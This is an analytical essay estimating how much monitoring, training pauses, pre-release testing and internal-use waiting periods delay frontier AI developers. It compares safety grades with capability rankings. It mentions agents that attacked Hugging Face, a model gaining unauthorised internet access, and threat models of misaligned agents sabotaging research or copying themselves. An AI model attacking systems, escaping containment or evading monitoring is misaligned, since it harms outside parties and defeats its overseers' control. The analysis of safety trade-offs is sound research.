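*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also by Gan, contains a formula for how much later a developer arrives if it puts less compute into research. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field:

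e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

T is how many months this period lasts if the developer gives a share x of its compute to capability research. At the reference share x₀ = 50%, the period lasts T₀ = 18 months. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace of research responds to compute. Gan sets it at 0.5, so four times as much compute only doubles the pace. The growth rate of research capacity, γ, is ε times the growth rate of the developer's total compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every twelve.

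Suppose the developer halves its research share to 25%. In 18 months research capacity grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.83, so the last bracket in the formula is 1.83. Halving the share multiplies that bracket by √2, which gives 2.59, and adding 1 gives a growth factor of 3.59. Research capacity takes 22.1 months to grow that much, so the developer finishes 4.1 months late.

A developer with half the research compute takes only 23% longer. This is partly because compute has diminishing returns, so half the compute still gives 71% of the pace. The developer's total compute also keeps growing, so a slower developer does its later work with more chips.

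The same formula can estimate the gain from two ways of cutting corners on safety. A developer could end its safety research and move the whole 5% into capability research, which would raise x to 55%. Or it could avoid a 20% monitoring overhead. If that overhead applied to all research compute, every 100 units of research would need another 20 for monitoring, leaving only 41.7% of total compute for the research itself.

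| Change | Research share | Takeoff period if ε = 0.5 | Takeoff period if ε = 1 | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18.0 months | 18.0 months | – |
| Research share halved | 25% | 22.1 months | 23.4 months | 6.0 months |
| All safety compute moved into research | 55% | 17.5 months | 17.3 months | 0.8 months |
| 20% monitoring overhead on all research | 41.7% | 19.0 months | 19.4 months | 1.6 months |

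Ending safety research saves about 16 days, and avoiding the monitoring overhead saves about a month. Gan assumes the value of ε rather than estimating it, so the table also gives results for ε = 1, where doubling the compute doubles the pace. With that value, the savings rise to about 22 days and six weeks, respectively.

The last column follows from the formula and holds for any value of ε and any length of takeoff. A developer that loses half its research compute gets the same amount back when its total compute next doubles, so it can never fall more than six months behind its original schedule. For the monitoring overhead, the limit is 1.6 months.

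This limit depends on compute continuing to double every six months. Safety overheads would cause longer delays if developers could no longer buy chips so quickly. If compute stopped growing, the overhead would add 1.7 months with ε at 0.5 and 3.6 months with ε at 1. Halving the research share would add 7.5 months with ε at 0.5 and would double the period to 36 months with ε at 1.

Some of the other assumptions overstate how much monitoring slows research. OpenAI's 20% overhead applies only to the inference it monitors. If that inference made up half of all research compute, monitoring would delay research by about half a month. The developer might also take the chips from customers, which would not slow research at all. In Gan's work on allocating compute, safety research that uses compute taken from customers doesn't delay any capability. In that paper's main scenario, customers lose 11.5%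 of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%.

Other assumptions may make the formula underestimate the total delay. It counts only the takeoff period and misses earlier delays. It also leaves out the performance lost in safety training, which could slow research if the developer used the weakened model to do it. If safety training made a developer's models 10% less productive as researchers throughout the takeoff period, the formula would give a delay of 1.2 months, slightly more than the delay from monitoring. No study has established how a lower score on a reasoning test translates into research productivity. A careless developer could also avoid this slowdown by using a less restricted model for its own research and selling the safer one, though its customers would still get the weaker model.

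Two equally able rivals would end up a month apart only if one diverted the full monitoring overhead from its research computing power and the other did no monitoring. If five developers split two to three in this way, the standard deviation of the time saved would be about half a month. With a six-month spread in ability and no link between ability and care, the winner would be less careful than average about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected if care had no effect on who won. These figures exclude safety work that delays a training run, such as OpenAI's two-week pause in RL training while it extended its monitoring.

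## Which safety work delays the schedule and which runs alongside it

A pause in training delays everything that depends on the paused run, but much other safety work goes on while a model is training anyway, without holding anyone up. Project managers separate the two cases by finding the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay holds up the whole project. A task off the path has float, the time it can slip before anything else has to wait.

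### A schedule for one model

The following schedule is invented, but its tasks are ones that frontier developers really do. The milestone is the model's release.

| Task | Length | Has to finish before | Earliest dates | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 12 weeks | RL training | Weeks 1–12 | None |
| RL training | 8 weeks | Final safety tests | Weeks 13–20 | None |
| Final safety tests | 3 weeks | Release | Weeks 21–23 | None |
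| Building new safety tests | 10 weeks | Final safety tests | Weeks 1–10 | 10 weeks |
| Checking the isolated environment for RL training | 10 weeks | RL training | Weeks 1–10 | 2 weeks |

The developer can release this model at the end of week 23. Building the new tests doesn't delay the release, since nobody needs them until week 21 and the team could start ten weeks late and still finish on time. Running the final tests delays the release by the full three weeks, because they require the finished model and the developer has to wait for the results.

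Checking the isolated environment costs nothing if all goes well. But suppose the check finds a weakness that takes another five weeks to repair. The float absorbs two of those weeks, RL training starts three weeks late, and the release moves to week 26. The general rule is

delay = overrun − float, or zero if the float is larger.

A careless rival that skipped all three safety tasks would release after 20 weeks. It would avoid 23 weeks of work but release only three weeks earlier than the careful developer, or six weeks earlier if the careful developer found the weakness. The total hours a company spends on safety therefore greatly overstate the time a rival could save by skipping that work.

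The delay also depends on when the work starts. If the careful developer had begun its check three weeks before pre-training, the same repair would have caused no delay. If it had waited until pre-training was over, the check and the repair together would have delayed the release by 15 weeks.

### Shared chips and engineers

The schedule gives every task its own staff and chips, but safety work often needs the same people as capability work. Suppose engineers who normally keep the pre-training run going are moved to the environment check, so pre-training takes 13 weeks instead of 12. The release then slips by a week, even though the check stayed within its float.

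In 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pre-training and inference to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Their new work may run alongside training, but their old work presumably goes more slowly without them.

In August 2026, OpenAI had to move many of its research workloads into more secure environments before they could resume. The company prioritized safety and alignment workloads, so capability research had to wait for engineers to move its workloads.

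The chips that safety work uses are probably the smaller problem. In Gan's growth model, even a 20% monitoring overhead on all research would delay a developer by only about a month, and investigating an incident uses much less computing power. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports expert estimates that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $15 million would pay for less than five hours of OpenAI's entire 2025 computing capacity.

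A company can't quickly hire more people who know its training systems well. AI may ease this shortage, since OpenAI expects its models to soon do most of its security work. But if a company has paused its best models, it can't use them for the repairs.

### Where real safety work falls

| Safety work | Usual place in the schedule | When it causes delay |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | Alongside training | If the developer won't proceed without a particular finding |
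| Building tests | Alongside training | If existing tests turn out to be too easy or unreliable |
| Running tests | Alongside training for early versions, on the critical path for the final one | For as long as the final tests last, and longer if they find a problem |
| Outside evaluation | Alongside training or after release, unless approval depends on it | If the evaluators get access late or find a problem |
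| Security upgrades | Alongside training if begun early | If a training run has to wait for them |
| Waiting for evidence | On the critical path | Whenever the next step is otherwise ready |

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activity inside a model means. Their work can slip further than anything else in the table without delaying the schedule, because developers routinely train and release models that nobody fully understands. A company that cut this research would free up some researchers and chips but would not bring any particular training run forward.

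Building tests usually has slack in the schedule too, but a developer can use it up by discovering late that its tests are inadequate. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. By then Astra already existed, and OpenAI was deciding how to release it.

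Developers can run many tests on early versions of a model while training continues. This saves time, but the final version may behave differently, so a careful developer repeats at least the most important tests at the end. Monitoring also runs alongside training until it raises an alarm. Under OpenAI's rules of August 2026, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

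Outside evaluation need not delay the schedule either. In October 2026, three weeks after OpenAI restarted its most advanced training, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Evaluators who report after a restart delay the developer little, but the model spends those weeks in an environment with weaknesses they have not yet found.

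Waiting for evidence, by contrast, is meant to hold up the next step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. They could write much of it in advance, but they can't collect evidence of how a model behaves halfway through training until it gets there, so some of the wait is unavoidable.

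### How long developers test before release

The time between training and release has varied widely. Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race, and that the decision had "real commercial consequences".

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card, and spent the seven months before its March 2023 release testing it and improving its safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, and that some testers of o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

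These figures exaggerate the change somewhat, because GPT-4's seven months included a lot of work to improve the model, while the 2025 figures describe how long particular testers had access. OpenAI attributed the shorter times partly to automated tests, but automation can't speed up the kind of discovery that took people two months of exploring GPT-4. The Financial Times also reported that developers often tested earlier versions instead of the ones they released, which keeps testing from delaying the release but makes the results somewhat less reliable.

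Anthropic's Mythos model had the longest reported wait in 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held it back for four months. The wait for OpenAI's Astra was shorter. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was expanding Astra's safety testing, and 25 days later, on 1 September, that the safeguards were good enough for release. Both models had unusually strong hacking abilities, so they are a poor guide to how long developers test an ordinary model.

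### The training delays of 2026

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered and stopped an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, and its first pause followed. It immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one.

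In late July the company also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns. Other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them in search of weaknesses, and extend its monitoring.

A second reason for delay came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which its own safety policy requires stronger safeguards during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack.

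After the two weeks, OpenAI resumed smaller-scale training but kept its largest planned RL run on hold. When it disclosed the pause on 18 August, a significant number of other workloads were also still waiting for better security. It restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. OpenAI did not say when the hold on that run began, but if it began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

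The second pause followed another incident, on 20 September, when a model under test gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and also stopped all inference with them, so its researchers could not use them either. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) concludes that the August improvements had been insufficient. OpenAI said it would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again to look for others.

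RL training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. (KSL dates the incident to 2 September, but Kahn, writing within a week of it, gives the 20th.) Frontier training now runs without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, adds that the company used its strongest models to search for weaknesses in the new environment.

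Anthropic also paused some RL training in 2026, as Nolan reported, but its longer delay was to pre-training. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company's next pre-training run, due to begin in November, would not start until January, a delay of six weeks or more (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Customers could still use the company's existing models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using certain new models for capability research.

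Neither company has said how much later its future models will arrive. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and confirmed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively.

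The lengths of the pauses are only a rough guide to the delays they caused, because a run might have had to wait for something else anyway. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pre-training some models and be about to spend the time on later stages of training as part of its normal cycle. In that case, part of the six weeks would not have delayed the schedule. Another reader replied that somebody would probably expose a sham pause after such a public announcement. But even a genuine pause could delay the schedule by less than six weeks if the chips and staff did other useful work in the meantime.

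A pause can also set work back by more than its official length. OpenAI's two-week pause in RL training left other workloads waiting several more weeks for new environments. Staff also spent time stopping and restarting runs.

### The lead between developers

Amodei writes that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This is one competitor's estimate, from a passage that presents Anthropic's delay as a sacrifice, and the sacrifice looks more impressive if the lead is narrow. The estimate does fit the earlier example of five developers with a six-month spread in ability, where the leader is typically about four months ahead of the second.

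That example can also show how often a delay would change the order. The table is based on the assumptions that only the leader stops and that its schedule slips by the full length of the stop.

| Delay to the leader | Example | Chance that it loses first place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | OpenAI's second pause | 7% |
| 2 weeks | OpenAI's first pause in RL training | 9% |
| 6 weeks | Anthropic's pre-training delay | 25% |
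| 50 days | Longest possible hold on OpenAI's largest RL run, plus the second pause | 29% |
| 7 months | GPT-4's wait between training and release | 83% |

A leading developer would rarely have lost its place by taking any one of OpenAI's short pauses. Anthropic's six-week delay is a more serious handicap, but the leader would still release first three times out of four. After a seven-month delay it would usually not release first, which helps explain why nobody now tests an ordinary model for that long. It would take four to nine six-week delays to erase a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers.

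The effect is smaller when rivals stop as well. OpenAI's largest RL run may have lost as much as 50 days, and Anthropic's next pre-training run will lose at least 42. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post noted that the two companies had slowed by similar amounts. The delays affected different stages of development, so they may not cancel exactly. Neither company has clearly gained on the other, but a developer that never paused would have gained on both.

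Small delays could also add up. If a company accepted a six-week delay with every new generation of models and its rivals accepted none, it would lose about four months over three generations, which is as much as the typical lead in the example. It would lose less each time if it learned to start its security work earlier.

The selection claim depends on how far these delays put careful developers behind careless ones. Suppose two of five developers accept a six-week delay and the other three don't. Even without the delay, one of those three would win 60% of the time because they are three of the five. With a six-month spread in ability that is unrelated to care, the delay raises that to about 68%. Delays of this size give careless developers a modest advantage, which would be larger in a closer race.

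### Delays caused by skipped security work

This calculation attributes every delay to caution, including some that happened because a company had not been careful enough earlier. A more careful rival would probably have avoided those delays, so they should count as time lost to carelessness.

Good evidence supports this reading of OpenAI's first pause. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest and had not covered all training runs in which models used tools. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, concedes in *The Defender’s Window* that the company underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks. The second pause fits this reading even better, since it followed a failure in controls that OpenAI had just strengthened.

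In August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic later also paused some RL training after incidents, so its guardrails had not spared it the same kind of delay.

The reply is weaker for Astra. OpenAI's safety policy required stronger safeguards once the model might have reached the critical level, whether or not anything had gone wrong. A company without such a policy could have carried on. OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it had an obvious interest in saying so. Both the policy and the Hugging Face incident contributed to the hold on the large RL run, and the published dates don't show how many days to attribute to each.

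No incident prompted Anthropic's pre-training delay, but some of it may have been avoidable. The company spent part of the time on security for its model weights, and people outside it had been calling for better security for years. If Anthropic had begun that work earlier, more of it might have fitted into the slack in the schedule before November. Starting earlier would have taken engineers away from other projects, but that would probably have been less of a setback than a six-week wait.

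A company that neglects a check and then has to rush it is slower than one that did it on time, as in the invented schedule. By this argument, some carelessness slows a developer down, and cutting corners saves less time than you would expect from the pauses.

However, the argument holds only if the careless company stops to do the work. OpenAI stopped after each incident. A developer that cared less about safety could have shut down the offending agents, fixed the one weakness they had used and kept training everything else. It would have saved time by neglecting security beforehand and saved more by not pausing afterwards, unless another accident, a regulator or its customers forced it to stop. OpenAI was careless enough to have the incidents but still responded to them, so its delays are weak evidence of how fast a thoroughly reckless company could go.

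## First to train and first to release

A model can do serious damage before its developer releases it, so "arriving first" can mean at least three things. A developer is first to train if it trains the first model with a dangerous capability, even if nobody has noticed the capability yet. It is first to use if its staff or automated systems use such a model internally before any other developer's do. It is first to release if it makes such a model available to the public before anyone else does.

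METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists harms that can begin before release. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, even if the company later withdraws the product or stops its staff from using the model. Loss of control can begin during training if the model can act on real computers, and internal use gives a misaligned agent more opportunities to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. Staff could also misuse the model in secret. Misuse by the public usually starts at release, unless a thief has spread the model earlier.

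Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so a model can do harm before its release. For the risk of losing control of an AI, who first trains and uses a dangerous model therefore matters more than who first releases one. The first release matters more for terrorism and crime.

### Two careless developers

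Which safety shortcuts help a developer depends on whether it is racing to train a model first or to release one first. A hypothetical careful developer needs 20 weeks to train a model, plus six weeks for security work and alignment checks that delay the training. It then spends two weeks checking the finished model before staff may use it. Release takes another eight weeks, six for misuse filters and safety tests and two for commercial preparation that no company can skip.

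One rival skips only the six weeks of filters and tests before release, while another skips only the six weeks of security work and alignment checks during training.

| Developer | Training ends | Internal use begins | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful throughout | Week 26 | Week 28 | Week 36 |
| Careless only before release | Week 26 | Week 28 | Week 30 |
| Careless only in training | Week 20 | Week 22 | Week 30 |

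The two careless developers skip the same amount of work and release in the same week. Skipping the training-stage work brings training, internal use and release forward by six weeks, while skipping release safeguards brings forward only the release. An outsider who saw only the release dates would think the two developers were equally fast.

The products also differ. One company sells a model that was well secured and well checked during training but has weak filters against misuse. The other sells a model that has strong filters but might be misaligned, and a foreign intelligence service might already have a copy of it.

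Evidence that cutting safety corners speeds up release is therefore only weak evidence that it speeds up training. In 2025, OpenAI gave some testers less than a week to test o3, which may have brought the release forward but did not make training finish sooner. The pauses in RL training in 2026 are more relevant, since a delay in training can also delay internal use and release.

### How long models stay inside the company

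Claude Mythos is a well-documented case of a long release lag. Its first version went into internal use on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. Anthropic says it held a 24-hour alignment review beforehand, the first it had done for wide internal use of a model.

In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Nature's *Too dangerous to release* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start in finding security flaws. OpenAI likewise limited GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber to authorised users. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

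The release lag was 105 days if measured to Fable's launch. It was longer for Mythos itself, which still had no general release in late June. Anthropic's staff waited one day for the special review, while the public waited more than three months by either measure.

Safety work took up only part of that time. Patel (2026) writes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a release also requires user interfaces, arrangements with cloud companies, legal work, publicity, and extra training for jobs such as designing slides. Anthropic may also have spent some of the time improving the model. A reckless company would have released sooner, but it could not have saved all 105 days.

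Release safeguards can also make a model much less useful to customers without slowing its maker's research. A government hold took Fable offline soon after its launch, and it returned on 1 July with an additional classifier. Saxton (2026) reports in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* that Fable's score on one set of debugging tasks then fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Only three of the twelve tasks reached Fable. The classifier sent the other nine to a different model, and the benchmark scored each of those as zero.

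A company's own researchers don't have to work behind such a filter. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two AI researchers quoted in Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". If they are right, even companies that are careful about release may be cutting corners on internal use.

The lag also shows up as a gap in capability. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compares Anthropic's best internal and public models day by day, using a chart from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The chart uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into one score, and dates each internal model from when most employees could use it. Between late February and late September, the average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the weeks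 when Fable was offline.

METR's scores for individual models, reported by the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), fit that figure. An unreleased system called Model 4, trained in September and October, scored 178.6. The public models Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 174.5 and 172.5, or 4.1 and 6.1 points lower. This comparison covers the gap in only one month, so it doesn't test Brinton's average.

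The time that a 5-point gap represents depends on how fast the index is rising. If it rises two points a month, the public would be two and a half months behind. Patel points out that a fixed lag hides more progress when models improve faster. If Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, a lag of two and a half months hides as much progress as five months used to.

Companies may never release some models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did this would look extremely cautious judged by its releases, but it might train its next model as fast as a company that took no care. Anthropic's spokesperson told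 Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Patel expects the leading company to stop releasing its best models, out of self-interest. Release work takes effort away from research, new models might provoke a public reaction over lost jobs, and reaching superintelligence first would be worth far more than a few extra months of sales. On that view, a long delay between training and release might be a sign that a company is racing.

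### What release earns

Releasing a model helps a company train its next one, because customers' money pays for chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put OpenAI's annual revenue growth at three to four times and Anthropic's at about ten times.

Suppose that delaying a release by six weeks pushes all of a company's later revenue back by six weeks. Its revenue on any given day would be about 23% lower than without the delay if revenue grows tenfold a year, and about 13% lower if it grows 3.5-fold. If the company could spend only what it earned, it would buy each batch of chips six weeks late.

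In practice the delay to training should be much shorter, because older models keep selling and investors may lend or invest based on an unreleased model. The exception is a company that permanently loses customers to a faster rival, since it would lose more than six weeks of growth.

Users also supply information by finding failures and abilities that testers missed, which the developer can use in later training. But not all of this information helps build a more capable research model. For example, a company that needs AI to write training code gains little from learning how well its models animate videos.

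Release can even reduce a leader's advantage. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that rivals can use a public model in their own research or train their models on its answers. It describes this as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, but still considers the benefits greater. Anthropic has tried to limit the problem by blocking some uses of its models for frontier AI research. So the developer that is careless only before release gains six weeks of income but also gives its competitors six more weeks with its model.

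### How much internal models speed up research

Internal use is more closely tied to training. If a new model helps researchers work faster, the company that can use it first will finish its next model sooner. The developer that was careless only in training then gains both the six weeks it saved and six extra weeks of better AI assistance.

METR's assessment is the most detailed public evidence on the size of this effect. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimated speedup on AECI is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*,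 2026).

Public models alone would have given a lower figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.)

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If the 80% figure is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 1.9 times, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast.

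Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that individual researchers must be speeding up far more than the company as a whole. Progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms, so if AI has doubled overall progress by improving only the algorithms, those algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast.

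Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast to double or triple that rate. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra settles on about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12 times. Under the same square-root assumption, removing a model that doubles researchers' speed would slow the discovery of algorithms by only about 29%.

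METR's estimate warrants caution. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors.

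Anthropic was more guarded a few months earlier. In the spring, it attributed the advances behind Mythos to human research, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*. That passage covered how Mythos was developed, not how Anthropic later used it. In the public version of a report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version.

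Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not accelerated significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

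In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The October report is better evidence because it contains measurements. Still, the effect may have grown since October, or it may be large in some kinds of work but too small overall to move the index. The effect may also differ between the two companies, in which case a limit on internal use would slow Anthropic much more than Google DeepMind.

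### What a waiting period would cost

Anthropic is now testing such a limit on itself. Lotz reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, the company can still study the model's safety, and its researchers can keep using older models.

Amodei has proposed that US law require a longer wait. Patel describes it as 60 to 90 days at first and possibly much longer later. During the wait, a company could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one.

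The delay to research is shorter than the wait, because work continues with the previous AI. Suppose that AI help improves steadily and multiplies the pace of research by g over a year. A company under a waiting period of W days always works at the pace that an unrestricted rival had W days earlier. But it also gets W days of work done at the starting pace, which the rival would need W/g days to do at the final pace. A year's work therefore finishes late by roughly

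W × (1 − 1/g).

The table uses the exact version of this calculation. The value 1.6 is the effect of AI help implied by METR's central estimates, and 3 is the top of the range METR considers plausible.

| AI help multiplies the pace over a year by | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no speed-up) | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1.6 | 5 days | 23 days | 35 days |
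| 2 | 7 days | 31 days | 47 days |
| 3 | 9 days | 41 days | 63 days |

Anthropic would thus lose about a week of research a year under its 14-day rule. In the example of five developers with a six-month spread in ability, if only the leader were delayed, it would lose first place only about 3% of the time with a five-day delay and about a fifth of the time with a 35-day delay. A law that bound every competitor would change the order much less, though it would favor foreign companies and any developer whose research depends less on AI.

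These figures could be too high, because a careful company would test the model before using it in research even without the rule. If that testing took ten days, a 14-day wait would add only four. The figures could also be too low, because the calculation assumes that AI help improves at the same rate with or without the rule. Slower research would delay the next model too, and the losses would compound.

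How much the wait slows a company also depends on what it blocks. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a company should register each version of a model with an auditor and then use it only for safety tests for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. Training could continue during that period. annawang argues that blocking further training as well would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. It would also delay them by up to 90 days.

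Patel wants Amodei's proposal to also require the company to release the model to the public and keep it available for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Patel argues that if a company doesn't trust a model with the public, it should trust it even less to design the next one. Brinton makes a similar proposal.

The condition would tie training to release. As a side effect, skipping misuse filters, which had gained a developer nothing in training, would help it get its next model sooner, unless the law also set a minimum standard for the filters. The imagined developer that was careless only before release could start using its model for research in week 43, while the careful developer would have to wait until week 49.

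## Whether the less careful developers are in fact ahead

Most of the least careful developers were behind in 2026. Among nine companies that a panel of experts graded in July, the three with the best safety grades also had the three most capable public models. If cutting safety corners saved enough time to decide the race, the least careful developers should already be near the front.

### Safety grades beside capability scores

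The grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven researchers and governance experts judged each company on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June. The institute averaged their grades into a score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

The capability scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so one point equals about 26 days of progress. The table shows each company's best public model on two dates.

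| Developer | Safety score | Capability, 3 June | Capability, 1 September | Months behind the leader, 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 157.7 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 161.7 | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 154.6 | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 152.6 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | 150.9 | 152.0 | 9.0 |
| Alibaba (China) | 0.87 | 153.6 | 156.4 | 5.2 |
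| xAI | 0.65 | 152.1 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | 149.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | 142.5 | 142.5 | 17.1 |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If the selection claim is right, the correlation between safety and capability should be negative. It was 0.90 in June and 0.75 in September. Among the eight companies graded in the previous edition of the index, it was 0.71, using the order Fortune (2025) reported.

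The same three companies still led in the autumn. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it was released on 9 November, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 in October, according to an earlier issue by Mantell and Stewart (2026).

Nine companies are too few to support much of a conclusion. A 95% confidence interval for the September correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.95, and even that interval assumes the companies are a random sample. Most of the pattern also comes from the gap between the top three companies and the rest. Among the other six, the September correlation is only 0.14. Without Mistral, it falls to −0.5, although the same five companies had a correlation of +0.5 in June. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta scored within 1.3 points of one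 another in September, less than the margin of error on each score, so their order means little.

The most careful of the top three has not usually been in front either. Epoch AI lists 23 record-setting models released between March 2023 and June 2026, counting reasoning models separately from others. OpenAI made 14 of them, Google DeepMind made five, Anthropic made four, and no other company made any.

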